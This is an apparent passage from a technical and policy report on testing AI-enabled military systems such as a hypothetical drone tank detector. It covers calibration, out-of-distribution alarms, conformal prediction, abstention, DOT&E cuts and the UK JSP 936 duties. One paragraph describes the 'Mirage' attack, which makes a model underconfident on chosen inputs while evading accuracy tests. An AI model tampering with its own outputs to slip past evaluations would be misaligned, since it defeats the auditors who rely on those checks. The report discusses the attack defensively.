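In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (June 2026) examined whether programme staff could act on the US defence department's guidance. They took an invented AI programme and an invented ordinary software programme through the planning phase of the software acquisition pathway, the department's main route for buying software. At each decision they recorded whether the guidance gave explicit, partial or no support. It consistently covered modular development and general cybersecurity. Guidance was weak or absent on controlling training data,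 tracing a model's origins, deciding when to retrain, and responding when performance drifts.

Other documents fill some of these gaps, but Lugo and Davis found that the requirements do not appear in the plans and reviews that programme staff work through, so each office has to interpret them for itself. They recommend a separate sub-path for AI. Their evidence comes from reading policy rather than observing programmes. The manual, which is not among the principal documents they list, covers some of the missing subjects, including the triggers for new tests, but a programme office that overlooked it would still have the problem they describe.

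### The cuts to the operational test office

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether the armed services test major weapons realistically. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. In the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he said that redundant work was slowing the delivery of weapons and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

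A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Other counts of the initial staff differ, probably because they include different posts. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 82 civilians, and a letter from members of the armed services committees, released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), gives 126, citing GAO.

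The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173, for several reasons. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that some of the remaining staff took on more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar kinds of warfare. The lawmakers' letter cites GAO's finding that staff lost access to the central store of test data for about two months. It also says that only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster purchasing route were under oversight in February 2026.

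GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but had also increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. This is good evidence of lost capacity, but it does not identify a weapon that failed as a result. Such a case would be hard to find because the people who would have documented the shortfall have gone. GAO made no formal recommendations, and by May 2026 the office had missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts affected testing, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The lawmakers, who oppose the cuts, also complain that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July.

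### Whether to field first or test first

Supporters of rapid fielding can point out that a test is always partly out of date, because the enemy may change its camouflage before the test is finished. Real missions supply pictures from exactly the conditions that matter, which no test range can do. Delay also does harm, because soldiers meanwhile use an older system or search the pictures themselves, and they make mistakes too. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of them from the CDAO, argue that the Pentagon must field AI faster than it fielded past systems, and that no AI system will be free of risk.

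The case for testing first is strongest for serious failures that are unlikely on any single pass. Suppose the detector wrongly flags one civilian vehicle in 1,000 and the army fields it at once on fifty drones. If the drones together make 25,000 passes over civilian vehicles a day, the detector will make about 25 such mistakes on the first day. A test on 3,000 civilian vehicles would have had a 95% chance of revealing at least one. Learning in use also depends on noticing the mistakes. The operator may never know that the detector missed a tank, because no flag appears, and after a strike on a wrongly flagged lorry there may be nobody on the ground to report the error.

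Much therefore depends on whether people can see and reverse the errors. If the detector only sorts pictures that analysts will review anyway, they can correct its false flags and check a sample of the pictures it passed over. Fielding it early is then a low-risk way to learn a lot about it. If its flags lead quickly to strikes, the same failure rate may be intolerable.

An army can also run the detector on live missions without showing its flags to anyone who could act on them. Fifty drones would pass 3,000 civilian vehicles in about three hours. People would still have to label the pictures, and the 3,000 vehicles would not be independent trials, because they would all be seen on a few roads in one kind of weather. But the army would have real data before anybody relied on the system.

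Testing and speed conflict less when testers join a programme early. In December 2025 GAO recommended involving them in planning how to buy a weapon, testing in repeated cycles, and asking users for their views throughout. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. Kapusta and colleagues also make approval conditional on checks that continue after fielding. Developers gather evidence for each claim about the system and renew it when the system or its conditions change. Those checks need independent people with access to the data. The 2025 cuts reduced both the staff and the access, which weakens the capacity to test before fielding and also the case for fielding quickly and learning in use.

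## Whether a system can tell when it is beyond its limits

Checks made after a system is fielded may reveal a problem only weeks after it began, but an operator needs a warning before acting on a particular flag. Engineers can attach a confidence score to every answer, add an alarm for unfamiliar inputs, or let the system decline to answer. They have to build and tune these warnings with the data they already have, so a change that defeats the detector may also defeat the warning.

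### What a confidence score means

A classifier first calculates a raw number, called a logit, for each possible label. A formula called softmax then turns the logits *z* into positive scores that add up to 1:

score for label k = exp(z_k) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all labels j).

The scores look like probabilities because the formula makes them add up to 1, whatever the logits are. A classifier trained only on tanks and lorries must divide its score between those two labels even when the picture shows a bulldozer. Training also pushes the scores towards the extremes. The loss keeps falling as the score for each correct label approaches 1, so a large network that already labels every training picture correctly can reduce its loss further by raising those scores. It then often gives equally high scores to its labels for new pictures, including the wrong ones.

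In a calibrated model, 80% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. To measure this, engineers group the test pictures by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. The tank detector's 200 test pictures might divide like this:

| Average confidence | Pictures | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 98 | 98% | 1 point |
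| 0.95 | 60 | 54 | 90% | 5 points |
| 0.80 | 40 | 36 | 90% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of pictures in each group. Here it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 10, or 4 percentage points. Average confidence over all 200 pictures is 94%, the same as the share of correct answers, so comparing only the overall averages would not have revealed the gaps within the groups.

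A calibrated model can still be useless. If half the vehicles are tanks, a model that gives every vehicle a 0.5 probability of being a tank is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot distinguish tanks from other vehicles. The Brier score, described in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024), penalises such a model. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a tank and 0 for anything else, so lower is better. This model scores 0.25, while one that is always right with full confidence scores 0.

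Engineers can often correct calibration easily with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number chosen on held-out pictures. If the logit for "tank" exceeds the logit for "other" by 4, the score for "tank" is 0.98. Dividing both logits by 2 lowers that score to 0.88 without changing which label scores higher.

The repair holds only for pictures from the same source as the held-out ones. Suppose the scores are perfectly calibrated on the test, where half the vehicles are tanks, and the drone then patrols the road, where one vehicle in 100 is a tank. On the test, a score of 0.9 meant odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a tank. The odds that any given vehicle is a tank were 1 to 1 on the test but are 1 to 99 on the road, so the same score now means odds of 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. A score of 0.99 now means a probability of 50%.

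Engineers who know the new mix of vehicles can make this correction. If snow has also changed the pictures, no such formula exists, and the engineers need labelled winter pictures to find out what a score of 0.9 now means. The error can be large. The US Air Force's experimental program was right perhaps a quarter of the time, while its confidence implied 90%.

### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution input is of a kind not represented in the training data, such as the bulldozer. An alarm for such inputs gives each picture a familiarity score and rejects those below a threshold. The simplest version uses the highest softmax score. Another, the energy score, uses the logarithm of the sum of exp(z) over all labels, which, unlike softmax, also depends on how large the logits are overall. A picture with logits of 10 and 8 has the same highest softmax score as one with logits of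 2 and 0, about 0.88, but their energy scores are 10.1 and 2.1. If familiar vehicles usually produce large logits, the second picture is suspicious. Other methods measure how far a picture's internal features, the numbers that the network calculates just before the logits, are from those of the training pictures.

Researchers usually report two figures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar picture gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar pictures that the alarm lets through when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. An alarm can have a good AUROC and a poor FPR95. For example, if the scores for familiar and unfamiliar pictures follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to an FPR95 of about 43%.

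How often a warning is right also depends on how rare unfamiliar vehicles are. Suppose 10 vehicles in 1,000 are unfamiliar and FPR95 is 50%. The alarm catches 5 of the 10, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the 990 familiar vehicles, or about 50. Only about one warning in 11 is right. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, adds measures based on precision, the share of warnings that are right.

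An FPR95 of 50% is realistic. *TriScore* (2026) tested alarms on four small image collections, with some of the classes withheld from training. Its own method let through 50% of the unfamiliar pictures on average, and a method based on the nearest training examples let through 49%. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives results for ten established methods on larger collections. On the hardest of these, where the unfamiliar objects resemble familiar ones, the methods let through 74% to 92%.

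The ranking of the methods also changed with the type of unfamiliar picture. ViM let through only 11% of pictures of textures, the best result of the ten, while the method that uses the highest softmax score let through 61%, the worst. On the hardest collection, the softmax method came second and ViM second to last. An army that chose its alarm by testing on textures would have picked a poor one for new vehicles that resemble old ones.

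*Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (Lee and Kim, 2024) tested alarms for unfamiliar inputs on MSTAR, an American collection of radar images from the 1990s that shows ten types of vehicle, most of them military. Lee and Kim trained a classifier on five types, including two armoured personnel carriers, and treated the other five, including two tanks, as unfamiliar. One alarm had an AUROC of 0.81. When they swapped the two groups, with a similar number of training images, its AUROC fell to 0.66 and its FPR95 rose from 60% to 92%.

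The same alarm also worked better with more training data. With the first five types familiar and all 1,784 training images, it reached an AUROC of 0.92. With 90 images it reached 0.53, little better than guessing. The alarm may therefore be weakest in the opening days of a war, when training images are scarce and the classifier is also at its weakest.

Published rates can also make an alarm look better than it is, because researchers choose the threshold after seeing the scores of the test pictures, whereas an army has to set it beforehand. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), on recognising individual radio transmitters, therefore reports the error both at a threshold chosen on the test data and at the one the system would use. If a new receiver raises every score equally, the threshold chosen on the test data rises by the same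 amount and the published error doesn't change, but a threshold set beforehand lets more unknown transmitters through. Lee and Kim also set thresholds from training data, and in one case a common method dealt correctly with about 97% of unfamiliar vehicles but only 33% of familiar ones.

Software that has to find objects as well as classify them can fail before the alarm has anything to score, because it may draw no box around an unfamiliar vehicle. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) shows that AUROC and FPR95 do not count these missed objects, and proposes measures that do.

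There is less public evidence on overhead imagery. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RS-OOD*, judge that existing methods and benchmarks suit it poorly because data are scarce, scenes contain detail at many scales, and conditions vary widely. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) provides simulated aerial images in different weather for testing methods of detecting a model's errors.

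### Why no alarm works for everything

Better scores may improve these results, but mathematics rules out an alarm that works for every kind of unfamiliar input. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), asked whether a learning method that sees only familiar examples can approach the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows. If a share *a* of inputs is unfamiliar, the total error is

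(1 − a) · error on familiar inputs + a · error on unfamiliar inputs.

A system trained only on familiar vehicles may be unable to learn which pictures to reject, because some unfamiliar vehicles produce the same pictures as familiar ones. Suppose 10% of familiar vehicles and 50% of unfamiliar ones give the same blurred outline, and the rest are easy to tell apart. If one vehicle in 100 is unfamiliar, accepting the blurred pictures gives an error rate of 0.5% and rejecting them gives 9.9%. If half the vehicles are unfamiliar, accepting them gives 25% and rejecting them gives 5%. The training pictures are the same in both cases, so the system cannot learn from them which rule is better. Fang and colleagues prove that, when no possibility is excluded, no learning method can solve this problem for any class of models that can both accept and reject.

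They also prove, under mild conditions on the class of models, that detection can be impossible even if familiar and unfamiliar pictures never coincide. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps. If the familiar tanks in the training data have engine readings of 58, 60 and 62 degrees, the data are consistent with a reading of 61 coming from either another familiar tank or a new vehicle. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the impossibility results to AUROC, so they apply even to a measure that does not depend on a threshold.

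Detection becomes possible when people can rule out some of the possibilities. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) confirms that detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap and the method can use as many examples as it needs. But if every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one, the system can use the simple rule of accepting only inputs within τ of a training example. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the training examples fill the familiar region.

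Filling that region can take far too many examples. If familiar inputs spread over a range about ten times τ in each measurement, covering them takes on the order of 100 examples with two measurements and ten billion with ten. Fang and colleagues prove that, for standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet that condition, but the number of possible greyscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels has about 24,000 digits. "Learnable" here describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit, so the result does not guarantee success with the data an army can collect.

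According to both papers, alarms can do well in practice because many benchmarks use unfamiliar pictures that are very different from the familiar ones. An alarm for a tank detector may therefore catch a picture from a broken camera but miss a new version of a familiar tank. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. A risk owner can ask the supplier which kinds of unfamiliar input it tested, and why it is reasonable to expect those kinds and not others.

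### A set of labels instead of one

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, returns a set of labels rather than one label with a confidence score, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It works with any model, even a badly calibrated one.

Suppose a classifier distinguishes tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and lorries, and the army wants the set to contain the right label 90% of the time.

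1. Engineers set aside 99 labelled pictures that they did not use in training.
2. For each picture, they calculate a strangeness score, which is 1 minus the model's score for the correct label.
3. They sort the 99 strangeness scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. The general rule is to multiply the number of pictures plus one by the target, here 100 × 0.9, and round up.
4. For a new picture, the software includes every label whose strangeness is no higher than the cut-off.

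If the cut-off is 0.65, the set includes every label with a model score of at least 0.35. A picture with scores of 0.95 for tank, 0.03 for infantry fighting vehicle and 0.02 for lorry gets the set "tank". A picture with scores of 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10, in the same order, gets "tank or infantry fighting vehicle". If no label reaches 0.35, the set is empty, which is a sign that the picture is unusual.

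The proof ranks the new picture together with the 99 old ones by the strangeness of their correct labels. If the pictures are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 least strange, in which case its correct label is in the set. Ties can only raise that chance.

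The guarantee is therefore an average over the new picture and the choice of the 99 calibration pictures. For one particular choice of 99, the long-run share of prediction sets that contain the right label, called the coverage, typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. With 999 calibration pictures, the difference shrinks to about 1 point.

The average can also hide poor results for some kinds of picture. Coverage of 95% on bare ground and 70% on snow still averages 90% if a fifth of the pictures show snow. If one vehicle in 100 is a tank, the sets could leave out the right label for every tank and still meet the target. Sets with a single label can also be wrong more than 10% of the time. If half the sets contain every label, they are always right, so the other half, with one label each, can be wrong 20% of the time and the target is still met.

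An operator would prefer a 90% guarantee for the picture on the screen. Vovk proved in 2012 that no method can give a useful guarantee of this kind without assumptions about the source. If no exact picture ever repeats, a method that guaranteed 90% coverage for each picture, whatever the source, would have to include every possible label in its prediction set at least 90% of the time for almost every picture. With only two labels, at least 80% of its sets would contain both. The calibration data do not contain that exact picture, so they cannot rule out a source in which its label is the unexpected one.

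Engineers can give guarantees for groups they name in advance. They can set separate cut-offs for snow and for tanks with 99 calibration pictures of each. Doing so for all 1,024 combinations of five conditions would take more than 100,000 labelled pictures.

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in war. Pictures taken in January are not exchangeable with those taken in July, and an enemy who studies the detector and then changes camouflage breaks the assumption deliberately. The software would still produce prediction sets labelled "90%", and nothing in the method would show that the figure was now wrong.

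### Two programmes that tried to build it in

DAIS, the British and American research alliance, worked on self-assessment as part of its basic research from 2016 to 2021. According to DAIS ITA's *Final Report* (2021), it brought together the US Army Research Laboratory, Dstl and a consortium led by IBM. Its main technique for this purpose was evidential deep learning, which trains a network to report how much evidence it has for each label. With *K* labels and evidence e₁ to e_K, the uncertainty is

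u = K / (K + e₁ + … + e_K).

Suppose the labels are "tank" and "other". With 18 units of evidence for "tank" and none for "other", u is 0.1 and the estimated probability of a tank is 95%. With 50 units for each, the probability is 50% and u is only 0.02, because the network has seen many such pictures and they are ambiguous. With no evidence, the probability is again 50% but u is 1. An ordinary confidence score could be the same in the last two cases. The difference matters because training on more pictures would help only in the case with no evidence.

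DAIS ITA's *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* reports that the method detected unfamiliar test examples in many applications, and that accuracy rose when the system deferred decisions on highly uncertain examples. The researchers tested it on simulated and academic data and said work was still needed to develop military datasets for evaluation.

Later research has weakened the claim that *u* measures ignorance. Shen and Wornell (2024) analysed a wide class of these methods in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* They point out that uncertainty caused by a lack of data should disappear as data accumulate, but the uncertainty these networks learn does not, even with infinite data. They interpret the methods as energy-based detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and conclude that when the methods work well in practice, they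 do so despite estimating uncertainty poorly. An army could still use *u* to rank pictures for checking, but should not treat a *u* of 0.1 as a measured amount of doubt. Shen and Wornell suggest that accounting for uncertainty about the model itself would help, though it would require more computation.

DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme took a broader approach. According to DARPA's *CAML*, current systems cannot communicate how likely they are to succeed under specific conditions, and the programme aimed to build systems that could. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence (AI)* describes a plan for three years of research and one year of demonstration.

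BAE Systems and MIT built one of the systems, MindfuL. Allen, who led the work, explains its method in *Towards Trust and Transparency in Deep Learning Systems through Behavior Introspection* (2021). The software reduces each image to a mixture of recurring visual features and measures how far that mixture is from those in the training data. It also groups the network's internal activity into "strategies" and predicts from the current conditions which strategy the network will use and how well it will perform. According to Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software*, the first release could detect an environment for which the machine-learning system had not been trained.

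In *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, Planer and Sierchio (2022) report results for a network that estimates a simulated car's distance from obstacles. They generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow and night, and trained the network on half. MindfuL identified more than 95% of the conditions that affected performance. It predicted the network's strategy correctly 90% of the time, or 100% when it could give a range of likely strategies. Its predictions of performance scored 99% when it could use all the detail about the conditions, but 80% when it had to summarise them briefly enough for an operator to use.

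These are good results for a controlled setting, but every image came from one simulator, and Planer and Sierchio report no test on real ones. They also give no figure for reliability, which DARPA's measures define as how well the system keeps to its stated level of competence. A deeper problem is that the part that predicts performance is itself a learned model, with its own training data and limits. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* compares this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who lack a skill also lack the knowledge to notice it. The paper proposes judging the self-assessment against an external standard, which again requires labelled results from the conditions in question.

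In 2023 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, listed CAML among its research projects. Its *CAML* (2023) says the project would help people plan missions, choose between machines and decide how much autonomy to allow. *Competency Self-Assessments for a Learning-based Autonomous Aircraft System* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) has since applied the idea to an uncrewed aircraft, which estimates its chances of achieving an outcome its supervisor has specified. In an evaluation on a surveillance mission with several targets, the estimate followed changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve the outcomes that mattered. A supervisor can use such an estimate before launch, when the plan is still easy to change.

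### How often a system may decline to answer

A warning is useful only if it changes what happens next. One option is for the system to abstain, which means passing a picture to a person instead of labelling it. The share of pictures that it does label is again called coverage, though the word here has nothing to do with conformal sets. Suppose the tank detector receives 1,000 pictures, would get 60 wrong, and abstains on those with the lowest confidence:

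| Coverage | Pictures it labels | Errors among them | Error rate | Pictures for analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% | 0 |
| 95% | 950 | 38 | 4.0% | 50 |
| 90% | 900 | 27 | 3.0% | 100 |
| 80% | 800 | 12 | 1.5% | 200 |
| 60% | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 400 |

The first 50 abstentions prevent 22 errors, but the last 200 prevent only 9. The best level of coverage depends on how many analyst checks it is worth making to prevent one error. If it is worth making up to 20, and analysts are always right, 80% coverage is the best of the five levels. If it is worth making only up to five, 90% is best.

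Analysts make mistakes too, especially on pictures that are hard for everyone. If they get 10% of the deferred pictures wrong, the machine and analysts together make 32 errors at 80% coverage but 43 at 60%. Beyond some point, deferring more pictures makes the whole system less accurate, even though the machine's own error rate keeps falling.

Staffing may set a stricter limit. At 80% coverage, fifty drones that together pass 25,000 vehicles a day would send 5,000 pictures to analysts. At 30 seconds each, that is about 42 hours of work, or six people on eight-hour shifts. If snow lowers confidence and coverage falls to 50%, the work rises to about 104 hours. An army that cannot supply those people will either leave pictures unchecked or lower the threshold, which brings back the errors. A high abstention rate in snow is still useful to a risk owner, because it shows the detector is not ready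 for winter.

A drone that has lost its radio link cannot ask an operator what to do when its classifier abstains, and a ship's defence against an incoming missile has no time to ask. Both need a default action for these cases. Holding fire is usually the safe default for the drone, but it may not be for the ship.

Abstention also fails when the system makes errors with high confidence. The detector would confidently label captured tanks "friendly", and they would not set off an alarm for unfamiliar pictures. An enemy can also make the system abstain too often by scattering cheap, odd-looking objects, leaving analysts with more pictures than they can check.

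A supplier could even deliberately make a model underconfident. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a study of when models should decline to predict, describes an attack called Mirage that lowers a model's confidence on chosen inputs without reducing its accuracy, so a test of accuracy alone would miss it. Checking calibration can expose the attack, because on those inputs the model is right far more often than its confidence implies. The check is unreliable if the auditors' data contain too few of the affected inputs.

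## What a statement of limits should contain and who must provide it

An alarm or a confidence score is useful only to an operator who knows how often it is wrong. Operators learn this from a statement of limits, a document, display or briefing that tells users where, how and how often a system fails. In Britain, the duty to provide one comes mainly from the Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936.

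Part 1, which contains the binding requirements, dates from November 2024, and the ministry promised to review it at least every two years. *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, still listed that version in April 2026. Part 2 is guidance on how to comply. *Supporting Resources*, from a website on military AI ethics developed with Dstl, said in 2025 that the Part 2 toolkit for assessing ethical risk was not available to the public. The Defence AI Centre, the ministry's source of technical guidance on AI, has published some practical advice in a separate handbook.

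### Reliable, robust and secure

JSP 936 distinguishes three qualities. A reliable system achieves its intended outcomes within acceptable limits, even if nobody can predict each output. A robust system responds appropriately to inputs outside its intended design. A secure system resists accidental loss of data and deliberate attack, including attacks through connected systems. The tank detector would be reliable in summer if it missed no more than the agreed 10 tanks in 100, robust if it warned the operator when snow fell, and secure if a printed pattern could not defeat it.

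In the directive's terms, robust error therefore concerns security, despite its name. To avoid confusion, a statement of limits should list the changes the testers tried instead of calling the system robust.

The directive says that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside its operational design domain (ODD), or guarantee that it will make no errors within that domain. The duties to test the system, inform people and monitor performance follow from these limits.

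### Which duties are compulsory

In JSP 936, "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks good practice that people ought to follow as far as possible. The table paraphrases the clauses that matter most for a statement of limits.

| Subject | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Operating context | Define it and communicate it to risk owners, operators and others concerned | Identify the ODD of a digital system, including its context of use |
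| Edge of the ODD | Demonstrate performance across the ODD, including boundary conditions and realistic edge cases | Collect verification data from inside, on and beyond the boundary |
| Beyond the ODD | Define and demonstrate a suitable response to inputs that people can reasonably expect | Match the confidence sought to the risk |
| Information supplied with a model | Give enough for others to use the model with an understanding of the risk | Include assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses |
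| Security | Tell the risk owner about all remaining known vulnerabilities | Reduce the opportunities for attack as far as reasonably practicable |
| Uncertainty | No specific duty for each model | Provide measures of uncertainty that different users can understand |
| Monitoring in use | Monitor both the environment and performance at an appropriate rate | Have an expert check outputs that support important or risky decisions |
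| Contracts | Require suppliers to demonstrate their competence | Consider access to data, algorithms and models |

A model must come with information about it, but the contents listed for that information, including known errors and weaknesses, are only recommended ("should"). A project could therefore argue that describing the detector's purpose and ODD was enough. That would be a poor reading, because nobody can judge the risk of using a detector without knowing its errors. Before anyone reuses a model, the risk owner must also be satisfied that they have access to the relevant information.

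The clauses also require different information for different readers. The operating context must reach operators, but the clause on remaining vulnerabilities names only the risk owner. Another clause partly makes up for this by requiring risk owners, when there is considerable uncertainty, to communicate the associated risks to everyone involved in operating the system.

Projects must demonstrate safe behaviour on inputs outside the ODD. Taken literally, this requirement is impossible to meet, because no finite test can cover all those inputs, and the directive acknowledges that nobody is likely to be able to identify them all. Projects can meet the narrower duty, which covers inputs that people can reasonably expect. For the tank detector, those would include snow, fog and a cracked lens. The statement should list which of them the testers tried and what the detector did.

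Many of these clauses do not name who must act. The directive says, for example, that the operating context "must be clearly defined and communicated", but not by whom. It leaves each organisation to assign the roles because organisations' work varies widely. A sensible division would be for the supplier to describe the model, the testers to provide the counts, the unit that flies the drone to write the operator's page with them, and the risk owner to approve it.

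The directive also allows for incomplete compliance. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state" in many respects, because many of the supporting tools are still in development. A project that cannot meet a requirement must assess and manage the extra risk.

### What has happened in practice

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises annual statements from the Responsible AI Senior Officers, the leaders who oversee the use of AI in 17 parts of British defence, from the Army to the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. It describes the work as at a "formative stage". Over half the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The greatest difficulty across all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. Translating policy into guidance for particular uses remained "an ongoing task".

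The officers reported on their own organisations, and most of the findings concern structures, training and intentions. The report does not give the number of systems that have a completed statement of limits, or the number of operators who have received one. It is therefore evidence that people now hold the responsibility, but not that a drone pilot, for example, knows how the detector performs in snow.

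Since then, the pressure to field AI quickly has grown. In June 2026, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* promised a new strategic approach and a legal and ethical framework for AI. The UK Government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* announced a unit with exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls. JSP 936 covers all defence projects that include AI, so the unit's tools need the same information unless the exemptions extend to that directive. According to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a new purchasing route for software and AI is meant to take three months, whereas contracts worth more than £20 million used to take an average of six and a half years. A project on that route will have to start gathering evidence about errors almost immediately.

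### European and NATO guidance

The European Defence Agency's white paper offers advice, whereas JSP 936 gives orders to a ministry's own staff. The white paper's strength is its attention to particular situations. The agency's *Use Cases for AI in Defence Annex* (2025) lists the people involved in each use and the likely effects on them. In one case, operators rely on AI to manage a network of radars, cameras and microphones, and some of the sensors fail. The operators are used to a full picture, so their workload rises when they have less information. The agency recommends frequent individual and team training in making decisions with and without the system, under different combinations of failures. A statement of limits for such a network would need to list what information is lost when each sensor fails and where else operators can find it.

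NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. One of them, reliability, calls for explicit and well-defined uses, with testing inside those uses throughout a system's life. The UK Ministry of Defence describes its own principles as closely aligned with NATO's. In November 2024 it was also supporting a NATO board that was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. An ally that shares a detector with the UK still has to provide its test results along with the software, because a British pilot can't learn from shared principles how the detector performs at dusk.

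### The forms a statement can take

A **model card** is a short document about one trained model. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary of the Defence AI Centre's handbook, the centre's template covers purpose, performance, risks and limitations, and developers keep the card up to date. CSIS says organisations across British defence now use the template.

A model card can be complete and still mislead its reader. Virginia ODGA's *AI Explainability Template*, a civilian form from an American state government, has one box each for accuracy, precision, recall and F1-score. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, recall is the share of tanks found, and the F1-score combines the two. The tank detector's entries would be 94%, 98%, 90% and 0.94. These figures would be correct, but they would describe only summer pictures in which half the vehicles were tanks.

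A **system card** describes a model and its surroundings. Whittaker calls it a single source of truth for system-level risks, and warns that model cards alone do not give enough context. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (CETaS, The Alan Turing Institute, 2024) describes a template for national security bodies that covers legal matters, the supply chain, performance, security and ethics. The blank template takes up about eight pages, which a risk owner can work through but a pilot in flight cannot.

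Powell and Oswald (2024) describe the **assurance case**, the argument for trusting a system, as the central document in deciding whether to deploy it, and the system card as one of its sources. They warn that assurance can become rubber-stamping if the buyer does not examine the evidence closely. Unlike a system card, an assurance case has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. For example, it would have to explain why a summer test supports flights in October.

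Civilian regulation in Europe has produced a similar division. *TechOps* (2025) provides separate templates for data, models and applications, to help developers show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, but an army that buys a civilian product may receive documents in this form and would still have to add the military conditions. JSP 936 requires this for civilian robots and autonomous systems, since the original design may have assumed benign conditions.

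The other forms are closer to the task. An ODD description lists the approved conditions, operating instructions tell the user what to do, and a live display can compare the approved conditions with the present ones. If the approved heights are 100 to 400 metres and the drone climbs to 620, the display can show that the detector is outside its tested range. This is reliable for height, which the drone measures, but much less reliable for a new kind of camouflage.

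People need the statement of limits in different forms because they make different decisions. JSP 936 says that explanations should suit the reader, and its definition of end users includes maintainers and trainers as well as operators. The table shows how one test result, in which the system wrongly flagged two of 100 other vehicles, affects four people's decisions.

| Reader | Decision | Most useful form | What the result means |
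|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether to believe this flag | One page of instructions and a live display | Where one vehicle in 100 is a tank, about two flags in three are wrong. |
| Commander | Whether to use the detector for this task | ODD description and a briefing | A drone that passes 500 civilian vehicles a day raises about 10 false flags, which somebody must check. |
| Risk owner | Whether to accept the risk across the fleet | Assurance case and system card | Fifty such drones raise about 500 false flags a day. |
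| Maintainer | Whether the system still performs as it did in the test | Model card and limits for monitoring | If one drone raises more than 20 flags in a day on a road without tanks, something may have changed. |

### A one-page statement for the tank detector

The following page is for the drone's operator. It uses the results of the summer test, but some details about where the errors occurred are invented.

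**Tank detector, version 3: limits for operators**

| | |
|---|---|
| **Use** | The detector draws your attention to possible tanks. Do not use it alone to confirm a target or to declare an area clear. |
| **Tested conditions** | June to August, dry weather, full daylight, grass and farmland, 100 to 400 metres up, standard daylight camera. We tested 100 tanks and 100 other vehicles, with one picture of each. |
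| **Missed tanks** | It missed 10 of 100 tanks: 2 of 60 in the open and 8 of 40 beside trees. |
| **False flags** | It flagged 2 of 100 other vehicles. Both were tractors. |
| **What a flag means** | Where half the vehicles are tanks, about 98 flags in 100 are right. Where 1 vehicle in 100 is a tank, about 31 flags in 100 are right. |
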